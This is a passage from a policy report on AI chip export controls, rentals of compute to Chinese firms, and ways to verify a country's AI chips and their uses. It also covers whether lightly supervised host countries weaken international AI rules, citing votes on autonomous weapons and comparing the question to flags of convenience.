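The European Union's dual-use regulation of 2021 has a more explicit test. An exporter needs permission to sell surveillance technology that is not on the usual control list if the authorities warn that the buyer may use it for internal repression or serious human rights violations. For goods on the list, national officials must consider human rights in the destination country. The surveillance provision covers products designed for covert monitoring, whereas AI chips are general-purpose products. The regulation is therefore better suited to controlling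 spyware than to controlling the data centres that analyse what spyware collects. Europe also exports few AI chips of its own.

Copying the November threshold into a human-rights rule would not work either. On the earlier estimates, a government could transcribe and analyse a million phone calls an hour with about 210 H100s. Those chips total 3.3 million TPP, a little over a quarter of the threshold. A useful test would need to consider the user and the purpose even for small purchases.

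### Can BIS enforce it?

BIS had little enforcement capacity before it took on this extra work. As of 2023 it had one export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australia, and it lost staff and funding in 2025. Supporters can reply that the rule makes sellers and data centres do most of the checking, and that its presumption against companies that refuse to answer gives BIS a simple way to penalise them.

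Relying on companies' answers works best with large companies that have a reputation to protect. A smuggler will readily give false answers, as the Earthmade indictment alleges happened in the paperwork for the servers in that case. BIS needs a way to check the answers, such as visiting the site or making the chips report their location.

There is also some doubt about how keen the agency is. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that people inside the government disagreed about whether to issue it.

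### Costs and lost customers

Even a data centre with no Chinese customers must collect enough information to prove that it has none. Katten recommends that banks lending to data centres abroad add export checks to their procedures. Before the rule appeared, American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls Balancing National Security and AI Innovation* warned that controls on remote access would probably slow AI development in the United States as well as among its rivals. The rule does, however, let a European data centre with ordinary customers keep buying American chips, and one that rents a small cluster to a Chinese firm needs no licence.

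The greatest losses will probably fall on Southeast Asian data centres that depend on Chinese tenants. These data centres may find new tenants, since demand for computing power is high. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. But new tenants may pay less or want a different location. Chinese companies that lose their rented chips will also have more reason to buy from Huawei. American suppliers would then lose some business, and the Chinese companies might not be less capable for long.

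The policy is also hard to reconcile with Washington's decision to sell some advanced chips to China directly. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replaced its presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for certain chips (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). The H200, which the administration had approved for selected Chinese customers a month earlier, has the same total processing performance as the H100. A Chinese company might therefore get permission to own chips in Shanghai while its cloud provider in Malaysia had to apply for permission to rent it equivalent ones. The best defence of the direct sales is that a licence lets BIS know who the customer is and how many chips it gets, but access to a chip in Malaysia is still easier to withdraw than access to one in Shanghai.

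### A rule that reaches back to 2023

BIS now says that the 2023 restriction on chips "for an entity" in China always covered a data centre abroad if a Chinese company had bought the chips, directly or indirectly, or was the main remote user, with more than half of the computing power. Lawyers have objected most strongly to this claim. BIS encourages companies that broke the restriction to report themselves.

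The National Law Review treats the reinterpretation as a trick, and Morrison Foerster calls the claims about earlier projects "contestable". BIS's reading has some merit, because the 2023 wording is broad and a data centre built for one Chinese tenant is hard to distinguish from a purchase on that tenant's behalf. But providers had invested on the basis of BIS's earlier advice about rental, and those who come forward may now be admitting to an offence that they did not know existed. Katten suggests that they consult a lawyer before coming forward.

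BIS also issued the rule without inviting comments beforehand, as Johnson (2026) notes in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. The rule is already in force, although companies can comment until 19 January 2027. A government deciding whether to build its national programme on American chips therefore has reason to worry that Washington will reinterpret today's permission in three years.

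### Evidence to watch after February 2027

Customs data should give an early indication of whether smuggling has fallen. A narrower gap between Chinese and Malaysian records would be encouraging if no similar gap opened elsewhere. Epoch AI's new explorer of chip imports, which uses customs records to estimate national shares, could help researchers look for replacement routes. A drop in Malaysian imports would be weaker evidence that smuggling had fallen if the Philippines, which is not among the five newly listed countries, began importing the difference.

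Prices would be a useful second check, because smugglers can falsify customs forms but still have to find buyers. If banned Nvidia chips became much more expensive in China than elsewhere, that would probably mean they had become harder to get there. Analysts would have to allow for changes in Chinese demand and improvements in Huawei's chips.

The number of prosecutions is a poor measure of whether the controls work, because it could rise if BIS got better at catching smugglers or if there were more smugglers. Inspecting randomly chosen data centres would be more informative, provided BIS published how many chips it expected to find, how many it found and how often inspectors were turned away.

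Customs records cannot show who is using a chip, so tracking rentals requires different figures. BIS could publish the total computing power it licenses for restricted customers each quarter, the number of applications it refuses and the countries where the data centres are. A sharp fall in known rentals would count as success only if the same customers had not split their work among data centres below the threshold. To check, BIS would need to add up each Chinese company's rentals across unconnected providers, which the November rule does not require anyone to do.

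## Whether a country's compute and its uses can be counted and checked

Adding up a company's rentals across unconnected data centres would require a list of the chips in each country, who owns them and what they are used for. No such list seems to exist. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, knew of no central record of the millions of AI chips that companies had already sold.

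Compute accounting means building and testing a record of a country's advanced chips and their uses. An inspectorate would register each chip and its owner, confirm that the chip is where the owner says it is, and check that the owner's declared work accounts for most of the chips' computing capacity. If nearly every chip is registered and nearly all of its time went on permitted work, too little computing power is left for a large violation.

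All three tasks have to succeed. A flawless log of one data centre's work is of little use if the owner keeps another 10,000 chips in an undeclared building. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a cheat would exploit whichever check is least likely to catch them, so the system is roughly as reliable as its weakest part.

### Counting for one model and counting for a country

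AI developers already do a different kind of compute accounting, which measures the computing used to make a single model. The European Union imposes extra duties on models starting at 10^25 operations, so a developer near that threshold has a reason to undercount. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes seven principles to prevent this. A developer would count everything the project used, including failed experiments and any larger "teacher" model that helped to train the final one. It would leave out free resources published by others and work done only to reduce risks to society. It could estimate missing figures but would have to give auditors an itemised report. Regulators would set separate thresholds for cost and compute, and update them regularly.

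The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 is a cautionary example. Its developers reported direct costs of less than $6 million, but that figure left out the cost of the more powerful model they had used to help train it.

A national count starts from the machines instead of the model, so it covers different uses of compute. Casper and colleagues would exempt safety tests so that developers aren't punished for testing, but a national count has to include them, because otherwise the chips that ran the tests would look as if they had been used for something secret. The count should also include the compute a ministry uses to run an open-weight model it has downloaded, even though the ministry used no compute of its own to train it.

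A count of each country's compute and a count of the compute used to train each model can't substitute for each other. If a company trains a model on clusters in three countries, each country's total might look unremarkable even though the training uses more than 10^25 operations.

### Registers and visits

The simplest scheme that Scher and Thiergart describe needs no new technology. As in the proposal from Hendrycks and colleagues, owners would declare their chips and report every sale, and inspectors would visit the sites to check that a random sample of the registered chips was there. If someone could move chips out and back between visits, the inspectors would also install cameras and guard the perimeter. Scher and Thiergart rate a register as highly feasible and think a government could set one up in less than a year.

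Sampling saves a great deal of work. Suppose 200 of a site's 20,000 chips are missing, or 1 per cent. An inspector who checks 300 at random will find at least one gap with a probability of

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95.

On the earlier estimates, those 200 chips are about as many as a government would need to transcribe and analyse a million phone calls an hour, so a visit can detect the loss of fairly few chips. But the inspector has to choose the sample and match serial numbers, or the operator could hide the loss with chips borrowed from another site for the day.

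New chips are much easier to register than old ones, because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips. An inspector could record each chip as it leaves the factory and follow it to a data centre. Scher and Thiergart prefer this to searching for secret data centres, because there are tens of thousands of ordinary ones in the world and an AI chip looks like any other computer from a distance. They think intelligence agencies might find a hidden site with more than 50,000 chips. Abu Dhabi's government cloud has a little over 4,000 Blackwell chips, so a secret site of that size could easily escape notice.

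The host country would have to let foreign inspectors into its data centres and perhaps leave foreign cameras running there. Scher and Thiergart had the United States and China in mind, and assumed that both badly wanted an agreement. They also think verification would be easier if chips were in fewer countries and buildings, even if ownership and access stayed widely spread, but supporters of national independence want almost the opposite.

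### Measuring location from a distance

A location check could replace some visits. A trusted "landmark" server sends a chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key that only that chip holds, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second. If the reply arrives within 10 thousandths of a second, the chip can be no further away than

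300 × 10 / 2 = 1,500 kilometres.

Shenzhen is about 6,000 kilometres from Abu Dhabi, so a chip there would take at least 40 milliseconds to answer a server in Abu Dhabi. A smuggler can make a chip seem further away by delaying its reply, but can't make it seem closer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) collects estimates that a network of a few dozen landmark servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

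Someone can defeat a location check by extracting the secret key that a chip uses to identify itself. They could take the key from a chip in Shenzhen and install it on a computer in Abu Dhabi, which would then respond to the check as if it were the chip. Nvidia's H100 already holds a key of this kind, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that it would be safe from a capable government that had the chip. They expected chips with better protection to take at least two years to develop.

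A separate secure processor beside the chip might be quicker. Engineers would seal both inside an enclosure that disables the chip if anyone opens it. Scher and Thiergart estimated that developing this device would take one to two years, and that manufacturing it and fitting it to existing chips would take another year. Installing it would require access to every chip, so the owners would have to cooperate at least once.

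Nvidia has a simpler tool, Fleet Intelligence. In December 2025 it presented the tool as an optional service and stressed that its chips contain no tracking hardware. On 30 November 2026, three days before Jensen Huang's Senate hearing, it announced that "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use the tool. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that it covers more than 100,000 chips, probably no more than one or two per cent of the world's stock. Nvidia will also keep visiting customers after delivery to check that the chips are still there.

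The customer installs the tool as a program on its own servers. The program sends Nvidia readings such as temperature, power use and faults. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) adds that Nvidia judges location partly from response times. On Blackwell and newer chips, the program can also use keys inside the hardware to prove that a chip is genuine and its settings are intact. According to Nvidia, it can't do this on the H100. An owner who wants to hide something can remove the program, but a cluster that suddenly stops reporting should prompt a visit. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has disclosed neither enforcement procedures nor penalties.

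The requirement also applies only to neoclouds, so it probably wouldn't cover a ministry that buys chips for its own building and doesn't rent them to anyone.

### The bills in Congress

The Chip Security Act would make location checks a legal requirement. A House committee approved the bill by 42 votes to none in March 2026 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*). By July its supporters planned to attach it to the Senate's annual defence bill (*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026, republished by the Office of Senator Jim Banks). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval it needed to enter the final defence package (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). The bill had not become law by 4 December, but it probably will, because Congress has passed a defence package every year for half a century.

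According to Eastland, the bill would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* adds that chipmakers would have to tell the government if they suspected chips had reached a prohibited user.

These checks may not need new hardware. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), an early draft, would have accepted regular on-site audits, timed signals like those described above, or certificates from an American company that kept continuous control of the chips. If the final text is similar, Microsoft could certify the chips it runs in the Emirates, but a ministry that runs its own chips would have to accept audits or timed signals.

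That could matter in the UAE, where government agencies no longer need a licence for advanced chips. The Lobby News' summary ties the duty to exports in general and doesn't mention licences. Washington might therefore regain some knowledge of where the agencies' chips are, but it would not learn how the agencies use them.

### Checking declared work against capacity

Suppose inspectors have confirmed that a data centre holds 20,000 H100s, and the owner declares a month's work. Over 30 days (2.592 million seconds), at 40 per cent utilisation, the chips supply

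20,000 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.4 × (2.592 × 10^6) ≈ 2.05 × 10^25 operations.

The declared jobs add up to 1.6 × 10^25. That leaves about 4.5 × 10^24 operations, or 22 per cent of the expected total, without an explanation. The gap could be innocent or not:

| Possible explanation | Evidence that would help to test it |
|---|---|
| The chips ran at 31 per cent of top speed, not 40 | Repeating part of a declared job on similar chips |
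| About 4,400 chips stood idle or broken | Low power readings in some racks |
| The whole site was down for six and a half days | The electricity bill |
| Someone trained an undeclared model, more than twice the size of South Korea's national run | High power use and heavy traffic between chips |
| AI agents investigated 5.7 million residents every day | Steady power use with much less traffic between chips |

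The main difficulty is that the 40 per cent figure is only an estimate. An error of five percentage points would change the gap by about 2.6 × 10^24 operations, shrinking it to 1.9 × 10^24 if the true figure was 35 per cent or widening it to 7.1 × 10^24 if it was 45 per cent. At 31 per cent the gap disappears. South Korea's developers probably achieved no more than 31 per cent on their national model, so an honest but inexperienced operator could look guilty on this test.

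A dishonest operator could exploit the same uncertainty. Engineers who reach 40 per cent but report 31 can finish the declared jobs in 78 per cent of the available chip time and use the rest for hidden work. They could also run the hidden work on 8-bit numbers, at about twice the speed, and complete roughly 9 × 10^24 operations in that time.

Whether a gap of this size is alarming depends on the rule being enforced. If an agreement limited training runs to 10^26 operations, this site would need 22 months of similar gaps to exceed the limit in secret. Ten linked sites with similar gaps would need a little over two months.

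Surveillance is harder to detect this way. The phone surveillance described earlier would occupy about 210 of the 20,000 chips. If the owner hid that work, only about 2.2 × 10^23 operations would be unaccounted for, roughly a twelfth of the five-point error. Using AI agents to investigate each of 10 million residents would take about 7,700 chips, and hiding that work would leave a gap of 7.9 × 10^24 operations, three times the error. Inspectors should notice a gap that large, and the owner would then have to explain it or declare the work under a harmless name.

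### Ways to reduce the error

Inspectors could test the declarations by repeating some of the work. During training, a developer would save copies of the model at intervals, along with a record of the data used between them. The inspectors would pick a few intervals, repeat the training from one copy to the next, and see whether they got the same result. This would take a small fraction of the original computing power. The inspectors would also need to know how efficiently the job could have run, or the operator could claim that a fast job had been slow.

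Baker and colleagues combine this test with sensors that measure the power use of the original chips. It is one of six layers of checks in their design, each meant to provide evidence even if the others fail:

1. Security features inside the chips, which would record traces of what the chips had done.
2. Devices on the network cables, which would copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared job.
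3. Power meters and similar sensors, used together with the repeated training.
4. Programmes for whistleblowers.
5. Interviews with staff.
6. Spying by national intelligence agencies.

Only intelligence agencies could do much without the host's consent. The hardware checks would require the host to let outsiders attach devices to its machines, or to redesign the machines, and then to allow analysis of the results. The inspectors could come from another government or a third party. A host could refuse, but other countries might treat the refusal as a sign of guilt, as they do in nuclear inspections.

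The analysis must be done somewhere that both sides trust. The host won't hand its models and secret data to a foreign laboratory, and the inspectors won't accept results from a computer that the host controls. The usual proposal is a small, jointly secured cluster that runs the agreed test and reveals only whether the job passed. Nobody has yet shown that this works against a government determined to cheat. Baker and colleagues list unsolved problems, including how to detect training data designed to fool the repeated test.

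Harack, Trager and colleagues, an Oxford-led group, are more optimistic about what is possible with enough preparation. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, they find that countries could verify some agreements with existing hardware, including agreements to pool resources for a common project, since members of a joint institution can usually see how it uses their money and machines. Agreements to share AI chips can also be verified, but only in a limited sense. The country sending the chips has to find the risk of misuse tolerable, and critics of the Gulf deals are worried about that risk.

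Harack and colleagues conclude that compliance with rules on what data centres compute cannot be verified today, but could be after five years of serious effort. Their plan needs special monitoring hardware in data centres and a jointly verified data centre for the confidential analysis. They deliberately made the task hard by assuming that developers can spread training over many small sites, that algorithms improve quickly, and that armies and spies want to keep their AI work secret. This makes their forecast more credible than if they had assumed good behaviour, but it still depends on governments making the five-year effort.

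### Which tools exist

Ansari sorts 20 mechanisms by how close they are to working. The table lists examples from each group and what a host would have to accept for each one.

| Readiness in April 2026 | Examples | What the host must permit |
|---|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud companies' billing records; rough power monitoring; visits | Access to business records and buildings |
| Near term | Chip registers; identity checks on customers; location checks by software | Disclosure of owners and customers; chips that answer signals from abroad |
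| Needs research and development | Counting operations on the chip; proof that a training run happened as declared; off-switches | Monitoring hardware inside the chips or beside them |
| Speculative | Training runs that start only if several governments approve | A foreign veto over its own AI work |

Most of the checks that an international treaty would especially need are in the lower half of the table. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. The leverage to require them comes from how few companies make advanced chips, and Ansari thinks this concentration could weaken over a similar period.

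Some parts already exist inside ordinary chips. The H100 counts its own operations, for example, but its designers meant the counters for finding faults, and an owner who controls the chip's internal software could tamper with them. One proposal for a more secure version would scatter 10,000 tiny circuits across the chip, each with a limited allowance of computation. When the allowance ran out, the circuit would need a new signed licence or it would stop the part of the chip it controlled. At about 40,000 transistors each, the circuits would take up

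10,000 × 40,000 / 80 billion = 0.5 per cent

of an H100's transistors. The space is therefore affordable, but nobody has built such a chip and let attackers try to break it. In another design, a chip whose licence had expired would run at 1 per cent of its normal speed.

The H100 can also run a job in a sealed environment that even the machine's owner can't see into, and produce signed evidence of which program ran there. In principle, this is very close to what inspectors want. Ansari says the difficulty is scale, because the feature works on single chips and a frontier training run uses thousands.

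No chip is likely to be secure against a state that owns it, and Ansari argues that it doesn't have to be. A government laboratory might open one chip and alter its circuits, but doing this to thousands would be extremely expensive. It may be enough for tampering to leave marks that an inspector can find later. A hidden flaw inserted during design or manufacture is a greater danger, because every copy of the chip would have it.

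Software can identify AI training from power use and network traffic, without new chips. In one test, it did so with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model. However, nobody had tried to disguise the work, and Ansari knows of no systematic test in which someone did. An owner can also split a job into smaller ones. BLOOM, an open-weight language model, took about 5.8 × 10^23 operations to train, which a developer could in theory declare as 58 separate jobs of 10^22. Inspectors who saw only one cloud company's records would have little chance of recognising these as parts of the same job.

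### Chips and sites that a count would miss

A register that starts in 2027 would not automatically include chips sold in 2025. Owners could declare them voluntarily, and inspectors could trace some through sales records, but nobody would know how many remained unregistered. If the world's stock of AI compute keeps tripling every year, chips sold before the register began would make up no more than a ninth of the total after two years. The unregistered chips would matter more for repression than for frontier training, because a few hundred old chips would still be enough for phone surveillance.

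Chips from outside the scheme are a more lasting problem. American law can require tracking on Nvidia's products, but it has no similar power over chips that Huawei designs and sells. The monthly reports that BIS now collects on some exports do not cover those chips either. If only American chips carry location checks, a government that wants privacy has a reason to buy Chinese ones, even if they are slower. This gap would remain unless China joined the register.

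Military sites are hard to inspect because a country may have good reasons to keep foreign inspectors out. An air force command centre, for example, has legitimate secrets, but it would also be a convenient place to hide a forbidden project. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI data centres away from sensitive sites where possible. Inspectors could also count the chips entering a closed base and treat them all as unexplained capacity. Other countries might tolerate 500 chips at the base but object to 50,000.

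A large data centre needs many engineers and guards, and any of them could report a hidden cluster that technical checks miss. Baker and colleagues regard whistleblower programmes as one of the cheapest and quickest options, but say that success depends on how many people know about the cluster and how loyal they are.

Whistleblowers have the least protection in the countries whose AI programmes worry critics most. In the UAE, an engineer who spoke out could face prison or, if foreign, lose their visa. Inspectors can interview current employees, but those who expect the police to hear their answers will give safe ones. Foreign engineers who have returned home can speak more freely, so interviewing former staff abroad may be the most practical way to get information from insiders.

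American law can help only in limited ways. The Senate passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act in May 2026, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that the act would pay informants between 10 and 30 per cent of the fines that resulted from their evidence, keep their identities confidential and forbid employers to punish them. That could persuade a freight agent in Singapore to report a smuggler, but it can't protect an engineer in Riyadh from arrest. The act also covers only illegal exports, so it would not reward someone for reporting a police force that uses lawfully bought chips to search phone calls.

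### What a count cannot show about purpose

If all these problems were solved, inspectors would know where each chip was, how many hours it had been in use, and perhaps whether it had been training a model or running one. They still couldn't tell whether a language model was summarising tax appeals or the private messages of people who had attended a funeral, because both jobs could use the same chips, the same open-weight model and about the same amount of power.

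To find out how a country uses its compute, inspectors would have to look at the data. The system Baker and colleagues describe could do this in principle, because it checks the models, data and code behind large computing jobs against rules the countries have agreed. A rule might forbid running a model on intercepted phone calls. But the host government would have to accept that rule and give inspectors a way to test its most secret files, which a government that wanted to spy on its critics would have no reason to do.

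The protections for secrecy make this worse. The designs are meant to confirm that a job complied with the rules while revealing as little as possible about its contents. This is sensible for trade secrets or medical records, but it would also keep a surveillance programme confidential if the programme broke none of the agreed rules.

Checks would also miss systems below the size threshold. Baker and colleagues concentrate on thousands of high-end chips running for several months, and suggest the practical threshold might be in the hundreds of thousands. They accept that much smaller uses could still be dangerous. Even a threshold of 2,000 chips would exempt both Poland's Helios and a 210-chip system for phone surveillance.

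Residents of the host country would learn more from a list of the departments that used a cluster than from a perfect count of its chips. The itemised reports that Casper and colleagues want from developers could serve as a model. A ministry might have to report how many chip-hours went to the health service, the tax office and the police, without publishing any of the data. This would require no new hardware. But a court, a legislature or a newspaper would have to be able to challenge false entries, and the countries that worry critics have few institutions able to do so.

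### Objections about sovereignty and civil liberties

Governments that import chips have good reasons to dislike these schemes. A register held abroad would give foreign officials a list of their most valuable computing sites. Iran has attacked data centres in the Gulf, so a leak of that list could get people killed. For these governments, remote off-switches are worse. After the Fable block, few would willingly buy chips that Washington could turn off, and Ansari thinks many would find such a power unacceptable whatever the technical safeguards.

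Supporters have partial answers. A location check can reveal only the country or region, which is enough to detect a chip moved from Malaysia to China but not enough to aim a missile. Inspectors also don't need off-switches. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites with the consent of the countries concerned and has no power to shut down a reactor remotely. If countries did want such a switch, Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve its use.

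Reciprocal inspection would be a more convincing answer. Scher and Thiergart imagine an arrangement in which the United States and China inspect each other. The Chip Security Act instead covers chips that leave the United States, so the American government would check data centres in the UAE but nobody would check those in Virginia. An American official could reply that American companies designed the chips and may set conditions of sale. That is a fair commercial argument, but it won't persuade anyone who thinks American use of AI also needs checking. Reciprocity would mean letting Emirati or Chinese inspectors near the world's most valuable AI models, and American developers would probably object at least as strongly as the Emirati government.

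The civil-liberties objection also applies to the host government. The state can use a register to see who owns powerful computers, and Sastry and colleagues have warned that an oppressive government could misuse it. In Kazakhstan, for example, officials could use such a list to find a university group running a model without official permission, or an independent newspaper with its own server. They could learn even more from cloud companies' customer records.

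The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, argues that timed location signals protect privacy and don't enable government surveillance. That seems right, because the signals contain nothing about the work a chip is doing. The claim is less true of a register with owners' names, or of inspections that test data and code.

A high registration threshold, such as several thousand chips, would protect small owners much better because it would exempt practically every newspaper, university department and start-up. But it would also exempt small police clusters, so a scheme meant to protect residents would need a low threshold for police and intelligence agencies and a high one for everybody else. Chip sellers could apply this without new technology by reporting every sale, however small, in which the buyer is a security agency. The duty would also have to cover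 rented and borrowed chips.

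## Whether lightly supervised host countries weaken international rules

Governments are more likely to let inspectors count their chips if they expect other governments to do the same. A country with plenty of compute and few checks on its government could weaken that expectation in three ways. It could attract developers who want to avoid regulation at home. It could stay outside an agreement, so that others see little point in joining. Or it could watch and censor its own people with AI until other governments came to see this as normal.

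Few international rules on AI exist yet, so the evidence is limited. Most of it concerns where companies have built data centres and how governments have voted at the United Nations.

### Has any developer moved to escape a rule?

There is no known case of a developer moving a training run abroad to escape an AI safety law. Electricity, investors' money and quick permits are enough to explain why OpenAI and xAI plan to use data centres in the Gulf. On the estimates from Phillips-Robins and colleagues, the extra 18 months needed to build in Germany instead of the United States would cost a 100-megawatt site over $750 million. Obeying AI rules is probably much cheaper. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expects compliance to cost a small fraction of what a frontier model costs to develop. (Planning law is regulation too, and developers do avoid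 it, but a quick building permit has little to do with how safely a company trains its models.)

Moving training to another country often would not help a company avoid international rules. The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever it trained the model. When Meta objected to European rules in 2024, it kept its new multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, off that market. Copyright law is easier to avoid by moving, because it can depend on where the copying took place. In 2025 Getty Images dropped the main training claim in its London lawsuit against Stability AI for lack of evidence that the training had happened in Britain. Nothing suggests that Stability chose its training location to avoid British copyright law, but another company could.

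Malaysia is the closest thing so far to a haven. Chinese companies moved computing there, renting chips to get round American export rules. Those rules denied them the hardware altogether, whereas the AI Act mostly requires tests and documents. Developers who won't move to avoid those requirements might move if a treaty banned their biggest training runs.

Belfield thinks other countries would not tolerate a "compute haven", by analogy with a tax haven, and asks why chip exporters would supply a country that undercut their security and their own companies. In July 2026 the US government eased its chip controls on the UAE in recognition of Emirati investment and help in a war. The UAE hasn't set itself up as a haven, but an exporter could have similar reasons to supply one.

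### How flags of convenience worked

American shipowners began registering vessels in Panama in the 1920s, partly to avoid American labour law and Prohibition. Liberia opened a similar register in 1948. A ship is mainly subject to the law of the country whose flag it flies, so an owner could hire cheaper crews and pay less tax without moving the business. The register earned a fee for each ship and often had few inspectors. Owners were therefore choosing and paying their own regulator, while oil spills could pollute other countries' coasts. In 1978 the Liberian-registered tanker Amoco Cadiz ran aground off Brittany and spilled more than 220,000 tonnes of oil.

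Port inspections repaired much of the damage to standards. In the Paris Memorandum of 1982, 14 European maritime authorities each agreed to inspect a quarter of the foreign ships calling at their ports. Inspectors could hold a dangerous ship until the owner fixed it. They gave no better treatment to ships from countries that had refused to join the safety conventions, so refusing was no longer much of an advantage. Later the authorities published lists of good and bad flags and inspected ships under the bad ones more often. Inspectors detained ships in nearly one inspection in ten in 2000, and in about one in 25 in recent years, though they have also changed how they choose which ships to inspect.

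Liberia still has one of the world's largest ship registers, and it is now on the list of good flags. The port authorities only had to make badly maintained ships expensive to operate, not change how Liberia was governed.

A developer that trains a commercial AI model in a lenient country must still comply with the EU's AI Act to sell it in Europe. Chip exporters could also carry out checks, because buyers need replacements every few years.

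The comparison with shipping is much weaker for a government's own use of AI. A ship registered in Liberia may never go there, but Saudi police can always reach a data centre in Riyadh. A ship also has to enter a port eventually, whereas an interior ministry that uses AI to search phone calls doesn't need access to the European market. Some ships also avoid European controls. Since 2022, hundreds of ageing tankers have carried Russian oil under flags such as Gabon's while staying away from European ports, where inspectors could detain them.

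A data centre is also much harder to move than a ship's registration, which an owner can change in a few days. This slows any race between host countries to offer the weakest rules. Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law, published for consultation in April 2025, would let some data centres in the kingdom operate under a foreign country's law, which is close to the reverse of a flag of convenience. A German company, for example, could use Saudi electricity while formally keeping German legal protections.

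### How host countries have voted

The longest-running international negotiation on military AI concerns lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human intervention. The UN General Assembly's disarmament committee first voted on a resolution about them in 2023, when the UN recorded 164 countries in favour, 5 against and 8 abstaining. The December 2025 votes come from the UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The UN summaries name only the countries that opposed or abstained, so "no objection" in the table means a country voted yes or did not vote.

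| Country | Autonomous weapons, 2023 | Autonomous weapons, 2025 | Military AI, 2025 | General AI law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Abstained | No objection | No objection | None |
| Saudi Arabia | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained | None |
| Vietnam | No objection | No objection | No objection | In force since March 2026 |
| Kazakhstan | No objection | No objection | No objection | In force since January 2026 |
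| India | Against | No objection | No objection | None; voluntary guidelines |
| United States | No objection | Against | Against | None at federal level |
| China | Abstained | Abstained | No objection | None; binding rules on generative AI |

None of the five host countries opposed either resolution in 2025. India and the UAE had dropped their earlier objections, while the United States had moved in the opposite direction. Voting for these resolutions commits a country to little because they are not binding, and a country without advanced autonomous weapons gives up nothing by supporting limits on them. Still, the votes do not show that the hosts are leading other countries away from common rules.

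Domestic oversight also poorly predicts how a country votes. India has working courts and contested elections, yet Human Rights Watch (2024) said that India, Israel, Russia and the United States had repeatedly blocked treaty talks. They could do this because the talks are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where one country can stop an agreement.

That convention's members met again in Geneva in November 2026. According to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026), around 100 countries supported regulating weapons with little or no human oversight, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed it. The members agreed to spend two years developing an instrument but left open whether it would be binding. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* names Brazil and Panama among seven countries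 that had proposed full negotiations on a set of rules. BIS considers Brazil a high-risk country for chip diversion, and Panama runs one of the largest open ship registers. A government with lax enforcement in one field can evidently still want strict rules in another.

The number of countries supporting rules on autonomous weapons has hardly changed since 2023. In October 2026, 163 countries backed a call to negotiate an instrument, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). That is one fewer than backed a much less demanding resolution in 2023.

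Support for voluntary declarations on military AI has fallen, however. About 60 countries endorsed one at a summit in Seoul in 2024, which India attended but did not endorse. Only 35 of the 85 countries at the next summit, in Spain in February 2026, signed its 20 principles, and the United States and China both declined. The Straits Times' *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI* reports that several delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies had made countries hesitant. The Dutch defence minister described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but fear restricting themselves more than their adversaries do. The minister named Russia and China as adversaries, not the Gulf states.

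Civilian AI shows a similar pattern. The General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue on its governance in August 2025 without a vote, so none of the five host countries opposed them. When it approved the panel's 40 members the following February, only the United States and Paraguay voted against. In September 2026, 22 countries called for AI under human control, with common standards and shared information about serious incidents. Neither the United States nor China was among them, according to Executive Digest's *22 países querem inteligência artificial ‘sob controlo humano’* (2026). Both endorsed the declaration from India's AI summit, but it is voluntary. Sina's *《AI影响峰会宣言》签署* (2026) says it had 91 backers.

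The United States has also recruited countries to oppose strict regulation. Its Pax Silica initiative, which coordinates supplies of chips, minerals and energy for AI, includes the UAE, India and Kazakhstan. In June 2026, 35 countries signed a Pax Silica declaration that commits them to favour pro-growth policies over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, said governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026).

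### Strict laws for companies, few limits on ministries

Vietnam and Kazakhstan have general AI laws, which the US federal government lacks. Kazakhstan's law bans systems that manipulate people or score them by their social behaviour, much as the EU's does. A developer looking for the lightest rules would therefore have little reason to choose these two countries over the United States.

But the laws do little to restrain the state. Vietnam's law, for example, exempts AI used for defence and national security. The EU's AI Act has a similar exemption, but Germans can still challenge police surveillance in an independent court. A government can regulate AI companies strictly while nobody regulates its police, so weak domestic oversight does not automatically create a regulatory haven for developers.

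### How much one refusal matters

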